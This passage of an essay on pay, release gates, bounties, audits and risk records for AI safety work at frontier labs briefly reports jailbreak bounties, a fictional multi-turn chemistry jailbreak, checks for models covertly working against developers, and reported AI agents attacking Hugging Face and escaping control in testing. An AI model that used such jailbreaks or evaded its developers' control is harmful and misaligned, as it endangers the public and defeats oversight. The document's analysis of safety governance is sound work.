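A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before launch, whatever its other merits. If the manager can't launch until engineers fix the fault, fixing it costs $40,000, while refusing costs the full $80,000 because the model doesn't launch. The manager then wants the fix even if the bonus plan doesn't mention safety.

The gate moves the pressure to whoever signs off, because the manager could still save $40,000 by persuading that person to call the fault moderate, accept a weak repair or grant an exception. That person will find it hard to refuse if they report to the executive in charge of the launch. If the gate requires a certain test score, engineers may train the model to do well on that test, and once the model passes, nobody gains from making it safer.

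Gates can also be too weak to stop anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (late 2025) criticised Meta's safety framework for setting the trigger for safeguards too high and leaving it unclear who decides. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had numerical thresholds but didn't specify what the company would do if a model crossed them.

Leaders can rewrite a gate that gets in their way, so it protects the public only from decisions by the managers below them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic gave up a pledge to stop training a model past a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The company replaced the pledge with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in binding themselves while competitors raced ahead. They may have had a point, since a rigid rule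 can block a harmless model or send customers to a less careful rival.

### What to measure

Both gates and bonuses need a measure of safety work. Four possible measures are easier to check than a general impression of how careful a team has been.

| Metric | What a good result suggests | Easy way to game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planned tests finished before sign-off | The launch date didn't squeeze out testing | Plan fewer or easier tests | Testers set the plan early and the launch team can't change it |
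| Time to fix serious findings | Engineers act on test results | Rate findings as minor or close them after a weak fix | Someone outside the launch team rates findings and retests fixes |
| Share of serious findings first made by outsiders (lower is better) | The company's own testing catches most faults | Give outsiders less access or dispute their findings | Set access and rewards for the whole year in advance |
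| Share of tests repeated on the final model version | The results describe the model that people will use | Call late changes too small to need a retest | Software logs every version and the tests run on it |

How the company calculates each number also matters. A team that finishes 36 of 40 planned tests scores 90%, but it could score 100% by planning only those 36. If engineers fix nine findings in five days each and leave the hardest one open for 100 days, the average time for completed repairs is still five days. The company should therefore also report the age of open findings.

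Findings by outsiders are especially hard to interpret. If a company finds 18 serious faults and outsiders find two more, the outsiders' share is 10%. If the company then pays outsiders more and they find six instead of two, their share rises to 25%, though the model is no worse and the public is better off. A bonus based on this share would penalize staff for inviting scrutiny. A board could still use the figure to judge whether internal testing is getting worse.

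Repeating tests on the final version is the best candidate for a gate, because a company can check a log to confirm that it happened. Repeating every test would take a lot of resources. Anthropic's biology and chemistry exercises for Claude Mythos 5, for example, used scarce experts and an earlier version of the model. A company could require staff to repeat every automated test on the final version but only a sample of the expert exercises. The metric still wouldn't measure how good the tests were.

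Raw counts of findings or incidents are worse than all four. The number of findings depends on how many faults the model has, how hard testers look and whether they report what they find. Suppose two models each have 20 serious faults, and one team finds 15 while the other finds four. If the company rewards low counts, it pays the less thorough team more and gives the other a reason to look less hard. If it rewards high counts, testers can split one fault into five reports or pad the list with trivial ones.

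Tying pay to incident counts encourages people to hide incidents, because those who know about an incident are often the ones who would lose money by reporting it. They can call it a near miss or deal with it privately. A company can still count incidents to learn from them, but when setting pay it would do better to reward prompt reports and penalise concealment, however many incidents there are.

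### Rewards for valid findings

Paying for each finding works better if someone checks that the finding is real and serious. Software companies have long done this through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, describes similar schemes at three AI developers. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) that worked across a range of harmful biological questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got through all five of its biological safety questions. Google offered up to $20,000 for faults such as an AI system taking harmful actions on an attacker's instructions.

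Unlike a launch bonus, a bounty gives people a financial reason to look for problems. But the company that pays it also decides which findings qualify. Google excluded cases where someone only gets a model to produce forbidden content, as did OpenAI's general programme. The two biological schemes accepted only approved applicants, who had to sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's general programme had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and its average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may be robust, but also that few people may know about the programme or that the company may be keeping payouts down. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

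OpenAI also required a fault to be reproducible at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor test of how dangerous a fault is. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet someone who tried it 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

A company could pay its own red teamers in the same way before launch. It should pay once for each underlying fault, however many reports describe it, and pay more for serious faults. A panel with no stake in the launch date should judge the reports. The engineers who built the model shouldn't share in the reward, or they might leave faults for colleagues to find. But red teamers would still have a reason to avoid long investigations that may find nothing, so a good salary with occasional prizes for exceptional findings is probably better than paying per fault.

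### Shared targets and Google's error budget

Another design gives product and safety teams the same target, so that both lose if either ignores the other's work. Google developed a well-known version for software reliability. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, explains that product developers were judged largely on speed, while site reliability engineers, who keep services running, were judged on reliability. The two groups argued about how much to test, and the outcome could depend on who negotiated better.

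Google's solution was the error budget, an agreed limit on failure. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that 100% reliability is almost always the wrong target because each improvement costs far more than the last. If the target is 99.9% uptime, the service can be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day period. Monitoring software tracks the downtime. Launches continue until the budget runs out, then stop until reliability recovers. Google usually applies the same principle to failed requests rather than minutes.

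Developers who skip tests risk blocking their own next launch, so they have a reason to ask for more testing when the error budget is nearly empty. Google says this depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) freezes all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs if the service has overspent its budget in the previous four weeks. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

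Teams can game an error budget by classifying failures so that they don't count. Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if wrongly classified errors hid a missed target. Teams can also agree on a looser target, which Google allows when they have trouble launching new features. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that a month-long freeze after one huge outage "may not be acceptable" in practice and recommends at least slowing releases drastically, so even companies that make ordinary software may relax the rule after their biggest failures.

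An AI company could use an error budget for small, frequent faults. For example, it could allow an AI agent to exceed its permissions in one in 10,000 tasks and stop adding features if the rate rises above that. With millions of tasks, the company would soon be able to measure the rate reliably.

Severe harm is too rare for an error budget to work well, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety, as it is with bonuses. Suppose a company would tolerate one severe incident per 1,000 launches. If the true rate is ten times that, the company still has a 90% chance of completing ten launches without using any of its budget. Misuse can also go undetected for much longer than an outage, or never be traced to the model.

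An unspent error budget would also encourage staff to take more risk. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that reliability engineers with an error budget no longer aim for zero outages and join developers in spending the budget on faster launches. That makes sense for a video site that is down for a few minutes, but not for an AI company that would be treating a year without a mass poisoning as unused room for risk.

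Stopping future launches also does little about a model that is already in use. Engineers can usually undo a bad software update, and an AI company can often withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw one after publishing the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that users who want to cause harm have no reason to install a safer version. For severe risks, a company would have to base its limit on results before launch, such as how often red teamers get past the safeguards. The limit would then amount to a release gate and have the same weaknesses.

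### Credit at promotion time

Career rewards, such as development opportunities and promotion, can easily outweigh a bonus. Guerdon Associates' *Global financial regulator makes clear the need to adjust pay*, a pay consultancy's commentary on the Financial Stability Board's views, argues that risk management should take the present value of these rewards into account. Suppose a promotion is worth an extra $50,000 a year for four years, or $200,000. If delaying a launch lowers the manager's chance of promotion by 10 percentage points, the manager loses an expected $20,000 on top of the bonus. If the company instead gives credit for a justified delay and the chance rises by 20 points, the manager gains an expected $40,000, exactly enough to cover the launch money lost in the earlier example.

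To award this credit, a company could ask candidates for promotion to describe the tests they ran, what they found and any delay they asked for. A panel from outside the launch team would then judge whether the delay was reasonable given what the candidate knew at the time. It shouldn't matter whether later tests confirmed the danger. If the company rewards only delays that turn out to be necessary, staff will wait until they are certain before speaking up.

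A team that is behind on its engineering might falsely claim that it needs another month of safety testing. The panel can ask for a finding dated before the missed deadline, though a determined team can usually find some fault to cite. Testers also need a route to senior positions that doesn't require them to ship products. Otherwise the best ones will move to product teams, and the credit will mostly go to people who do testing on the side.

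### Cash for people who judge risk

The people who rate the findings, approve the fixes and decide whether a model passes the gate can lose a lot of money if they hold shares and their warning delays a profitable launch. Even an honest person finds an ambiguous result more reassuring when they would profit from the launch. Paying these people in cash instead of equity would remove much of this conflict of interest.

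Bank regulators have a similar principle. The Financial Stability Board has stated since 2009 that staff who control risk should be paid independently of the business areas they oversee. A large bank can arguably give its risk officers some shares, because no single trading desk determines the share price. But at an AI company whose value depends on its next model, the share price is closely tied to the launch that the evaluator is judging.

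Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that elects most of the company's board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the company's October 2026 prospectus, each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash. Trustees can't hold Anthropic shares, and their pay can't depend on profits or on what the company does. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment to the trust, it presented this arrangement as part of the trustees' independence from management and investors. The rule doesn't cover the board itself, since directors who don't work for the company will receive $100,000 in cash and annual stock awards worth $325,000.

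One objection is that equity makes a warning more credible, because colleagues know that an evaluator who has a fortune in shares and still says the launch should stop means it. But a company should act on the evidence, however much money the evaluator stood to lose, and equity may also prevent some warnings from being given at all. A more practical objection is that engineers may confide less in evaluators whose pay marks them as outsiders, and evaluators depend on engineers to tell them where a model is weak.

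Cost is a weaker objection. Young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash, and replacing everyone's equity would be very expensive, but only a few evaluators would need to be paid in cash instead. If 30 of them each receive $500,000 a year in shares, the switch would cost $15 million a year, which a leading AI company can afford. The company would also have to deal with the shares they already own, perhaps by having them sell and invest the proceeds in a broad fund.

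Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity doesn't make them fully independent, because they still need their employer to survive and their boss still decides whether they keep their jobs. They also lose a shareholder's financial reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company. And it is hard to decide which employees should be paid this way. Cash pay for testers would make their reports more trustworthy, but it wouldn't change the incentives of the executive who decides on the launch. Cash makes most sense for the few people who rate risks, because outsiders can't easily check their judgement and the cost is small.

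A company can also try to hire people who care less about money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if a decision made for safety reasons made its stock worthless. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off some people mainly interested in the shares, but candidates can easily give the answer the company wants to hear. Fore also mentions that some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get through the hiring process.

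### Limits on profit

A company can limit how much all its owners can earn instead of changing individual pay. OpenAI did this with its "capped-profit" structure, which put a ceiling on returns to investors and employees and gave a nonprofit control of the business. In late 2024, it announced plans to overhaul the structure. A cap affects launch decisions only when the owners are close to reaching it. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million and the cap is $3 million. A delay that lowers their value by 1% costs the employee $10,000, just as it would without a cap. If the shares would be worth $5 million without the cap, the same delay costs the employee nothing.

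In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss doubts that caps on financial returns do much to protect the public. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to their technology, and a cap doesn't affect that access. Other owners can profit through separate business deals with the startup. Weiss also argues that a cap can discourage owners from accepting a loss today for an uncertain gain later, as stricter safety standards often require.

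## Written risk decisions and readiness for outside audit

If a company grants an exception to a release gate only in a meeting, a promotion panel or an auditor has nothing to examine afterwards. The company can instead require somebody to sign a risk acceptance record, a document that states which known risk the company is taking, who decided to take it, on what evidence and for how long.

In the fictional record below, the red team hasn't finished one of its tests and the product side wants to launch anyway.

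| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Launch Heron 3 to all paying customers on 14 May |
| Known risk | Someone could spread a dangerous chemistry question over a long conversation and get an answer that the model would refuse to give in a single message |
| Evidence | Filters stopped 197 of 200 single-message attempts. In long conversations, red teamers got a dangerous answer in 2 of the first 12 sessions |
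| Test not finished | 28 of 40 planned long-conversation sessions, which need nine more working days |
| Benefit claimed | A hospital group will sign a $6 million contract if the model is available by 15 May. Launching early has no safety benefit |
| Temporary safeguard | Software ends any conversation about chemistry after ten messages |
| Decision-maker | Dana Whitlock, chief product officer. If Whitlock leaves, the successor has to sign again |
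| Dissent | "Two in 12 is too many, and users can get round the message limit by opening a new conversation. I would wait." Omar Reyes, head of red teaming |
| Expiry | 28 May, or the day a fifth session succeeds. Unless someone renews the record, engineers then switch off chemistry answers |

By giving numbers, Whitlock made a more specific commitment than a statement that long-conversation testing was under way and looked encouraging, which nobody could later have shown to be wrong. Two successes in 12 sessions are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%, so Whitlock is mostly accepting uncertainty about the risk. If red teamers finished all 40 sessions and seven succeeded, the range would narrow to roughly 7% to 33%, which is still wide but would rule out the hopeful reading that the first two successes were flukes.

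Reyes writes the dissent personally, because a summary by the executive who overruled it would probably be milder. Without an expiry date, a two-week exception can last as long as the model does. The record also has to name a person, because if it named only a team and that team were dissolved, it could end up with no owner. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes how OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

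### Using the record in reviews and bonuses

The manager in the previous section lost $40,000 of a launch bonus by fixing a fault before launch and might have lost only $5,000 by ignoring it. If the company holds back $40,000 of the launch bonus until someone outside the launch team closes the record, ignoring the fault would cost the manager $45,000, so fixing it would be cheaper. But the manager could also launch on time, fix the fault afterwards and lose nothing. The record is therefore much better at ensuring that a test happens eventually than at ensuring it happens before launch, and users bear the risk in the meantime. One remedy is to limit each team to, say, two open records at a time, so that it must close one before it can get a third exception.

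A promotion panel can also use a year of records to check how many a manager closed on time, how often the manager renewed them, and whether the claimed benefits appeared. If a manager justified six early launches by predicting $30 million in contracts, but customers signed for only $4 million, the manager's seventh claim deserves less trust. The records let Reyes point to a dated objection.

The company shouldn't punish the signatory simply because harm followed. Executives would respond by having someone junior sign or by writing too vaguely to be held to anything. Leaving out known evidence or letting a record lapse is a fairer reason to cut a bonus. The signatory also needs the authority to delay the launch, because otherwise the signature only determines who takes the blame.

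### What three developers write down

Among published policies, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, comes closest to such a record. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering many models at once, in which the company explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy.

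| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| What staff write | A justification for accepting the remaining risk, with the conditions that would undo it | A Risk Report, plus an extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable | A safety case for each critical capability that the model has reached |
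| What the public sees | System cards or other reports at launch | System cards and a redacted Risk Report | Model cards and, for some models, a report on the framework's tests |
| If rivals lack safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, with public notice | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone | Adoption of the protocols may depend on what rivals do |

None of the three promises to publish dissent. Anthropic does send internal feedback on a Risk Report to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Both safeguards were stronger in February, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for feedback from separate internal reviewers and gave all regular-clearance staff the unredacted report. The July version only requires the company to solicit internal feedback. Anthropic says fewer employees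 see the full report because of highly sensitive information and the company's growth. That is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

For models under EU law, OpenAI updates its report if it has good reason to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether an update is due. It regards this routine update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The new model would get its own assessment, but the old model may stay in use. If a company releases models every few weeks, this exception could apply most of the time.

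### Promises that depend on rivals

All three developers leave themselves room to respond to less careful competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework could allow the release of even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. To make this adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, judge that following the rival would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the rival.

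Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pause pledge, which had covered both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

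Anthropic now commits to pausing in only two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either case applies. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

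The change also affects incentives inside the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a forum post by someone who developed the idea of these policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It describes the original aim as creating "forcing functions". If a company can't train its next model until certain protections exist, everyone who wants that model has a reason to help build them. The February policy replaced this requirement with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Missing a goal is embarrassing but doesn't delay a launch.

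Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's reasoning about rivals fits the race models described earlier, but so does the case for a credible promise to go slowly, which can slow competitors too. Such a promise loses much of that effect if the company can set it aside because of competition, and the people who decide whether a rival is careless enough to justify that are the ones who want to launch. Anthropic partly offsets this by requiring more approvals than an ordinary launch needs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report when a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

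### What an auditor needs

A company could write a convincing record of tests that nobody ran. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with access to confidential material verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. They think current audits reach at most the first of four levels, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and assess the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct an audit at the top two levels.

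Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff and, though it is easy to overlook, data on how the company allocates computing power. OpenAI reportedly never gave its superalignment team the chips it had promised, and an auditor with allocation records could have found that out without relying on a complaint.

Being ready for an audit takes a lot of routine work. Staff have to log which version of a model each test used, keep failed results alongside successful ones, and store risk acceptance records where an auditor can compare them with the test logs. Lawyers have to agree in advance on how auditors may handle secrets. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days. The company therefore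 needs a way to tell the auditor about changes, so that it doesn't advertise an audit of a model it no longer runs.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports illustrate what independence involves. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with any of its staff, and their organisation shouldn't get all its revenue from Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. However, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision. The outside review can embarrass the company or improve the next report, but it isn't set up to delay a launch. Anthropic is trying to move the outside review ahead of the board's own.

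METR's earlier reviews are examples of this. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the published text left out nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it pointed out. Such a statement takes little effort to add, and readers can learn from it how much they can't see.

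### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outsiders would work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only material in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged exchanges with lawyers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, but cannot reveal the removed material.

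Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers, with only METR at the top. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme that followed in November is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four assessors' tasks. Apollo Research checks whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). Transluce examines the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models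 during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms for Apollo's six-person team are the most detailed, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

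The main complaint is about assessors' access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Another objection, in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is that OpenAI also gets to approve individual members of the research teams in many cases.

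Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which may be a more important gap for incentives. The assessments could reveal a dangerous tendency in a model without revealing that an executive had let a risk acceptance lapse. Transluce may come closer to checking this in a follow-up planned for early 2027, which is supposed to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

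### METR's correction of Anthropic

Deep access can help outside reviewers challenge a company's risk assessment. In November, METR published a review concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. The rate matters because Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic AI-driven acceleration as a threshold for stricter measures.

After an 11-week investigation, METR also published its own estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the increase to AI. The investigation covered unreleased models, some of which finished training after the August report, so later evidence may explain part of the difference.

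In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold already looked crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model past that threshold and omits important information.

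METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic still redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons could be true, but a reader of the public version can't tell how much each contributed to the redactions.

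### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating rewards. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists several possible indicators of one. One indicator is that a company sets incentives, and gives staff who assess and reduce risks enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. The Code doesn't mention bonuses, equity or promotion, and a signatory could satisfy the measure in other ways, such as by showing through anonymous surveys that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. But an official who asks about risk culture can cite this text when asking how the company pays its testers.

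American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require published frameworks, with incident reports due within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. A company at the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone will rarely make a month's delay worthwhile. Published frameworks probably have more effect, because investors, journalists and prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with what it promised.

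Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that starts collecting test logs and signed decisions only when the auditor arrives will have no reliable record of the preceding months.

Audits also depend on employees who will speak up when a record is wrong. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and to more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly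 updates on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In a policy published in March 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful for someone in Reyes's position who suspects a colleague has softened a record but can't prove it.

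Protection from retaliation is hard to enforce because a company can punish an employee without dismissing them, for example with a poor review or a smaller allocation of chips, and can usually give another explanation. Dated dissents help here as well, because they let an investigator compare the employee's ratings before and after the objection.

### The fear of lawsuits

Lawyers often advise clients not to write down more than they have to, and a signed risk acceptance record is strong evidence that the company knew about the risk. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why executives might worry. The state sued in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office accuses the company of testing models that it "knew to be dangerous"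 in a flawed environment. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations.

Someone who reads that complaint may conclude that it is safer to discuss risks by phone, or to copy in a lawyer and call the discussion legal advice. Copying in a lawyer could undermine even Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which does not give METR access to legally privileged information. If a company sent every difficult launch decision through its legal department, embedded assessors could miss the most important documents despite having access to nearly everything else.

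Disclosing or recording too little also creates legal risk. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published a detailed technical report. A company without records also has trouble proving that it was careful. If Heron 3 caused harm, Whitlock's record would show that the company knew about the danger, but also that it had limited conversations and set a date for finishing the test. Without that record, a prosecutor could still find Reyes's warning in an old chat message, but no evidence that anyone had considered it.

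The law could reduce the risk of being candid. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours (limited legal protection) for good-faith safety research and auditing, on terms that still leave victims a remedy. This would mostly help auditors. Extending it to a company's internal decisions would be harder to justify, because a firm could then excuse a reckless launch by documenting it. More simply, a company can classify launch decisions as business decisions, have staff record them outside channels covered by legal privilege, and have lawyers give their advice separately.

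Fear of lawsuits probably won't stop companies from keeping written records, since regulators increasingly demand them. It is more likely to make the records vague, so that they say "residual risk is acceptable" instead of giving a test result such as "2 of 12". An auditor can catch this by comparing the record with the test logs and asking the testers what they wrote in the first draft, but only if the auditor can talk to testers whom management didn't choose.

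### Audits that reward paperwork

Anthropic's first policy shows how a rule can favour punctuality over quality. It required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the extra time had produced better results. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. More seriously, Anthropic also disclosed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An auditor who checked only the dates would have found the harmless delay but not these omissions, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

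The same risk applies to Anthropic's annual outside review of whether it follows its policy, which by design examines "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A bonus tied to passing that review would pay staff for completing paperwork. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's, to change the scope when they find something unexpected, and to guard their criteria against gaming. They also call for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. A field experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports this idea.

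Judging substance takes far more work than checking files. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI, spending six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Paperwork can at least help such a team decide where to start. An auditor who sees 28 sessions missing from a test plan and an expiry date that has passed knows whom to interview first.

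## What company filings show about pay and safety

The most detailed public evidence on executive pay comes from the annual proxy statements of listed American companies. Boards use these documents partly to praise their own management, but the weights, targets and payouts are fairly trustworthy because a false figure can lead to a lawsuit. Microsoft's statements are especially useful here because the company sells AI models, including OpenAI's, and since 2024 has based part of its leaders' pay on security, meaning the protection of its systems and its customers' data from hackers. Securing a cloud service differs from testing a model before release, but both take engineers' time, can delay new features, and guard against harm that might never happen.

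### From two breaches to a bonus category

Chinese hackers got into US officials' accounts in 2023, and Russian hackers got into Microsoft leaders' accounts in early 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the first attack. In May 2024, Charlie Bell, who then ran Microsoft's security business, announced an expansion of the company's security plan, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Security above all else*, Bell promised to put security ahead of all other features and to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards the plan's milestones.

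Many of the milestones would suit a bonus plan because an auditor could measure them. For example, Microsoft aimed to protect 100% of user accounts with phishing-resistant logins, keep 100% of its security logs for at least two years, and fix serious flaws in its cloud services faster. In August 2024, the company also made security a core priority in every employee's performance review.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was the first executive at the company to lose pay over security, though no formula required it. In Microsoft's 2024 *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, the board's compensation committee explains that Nadella had qualified for a cash bonus of $10.66 million for the fiscal year ending in June 2024. He asked the board to reduce it to reflect his personal accountability for security, and the board paid him $5.2 million.

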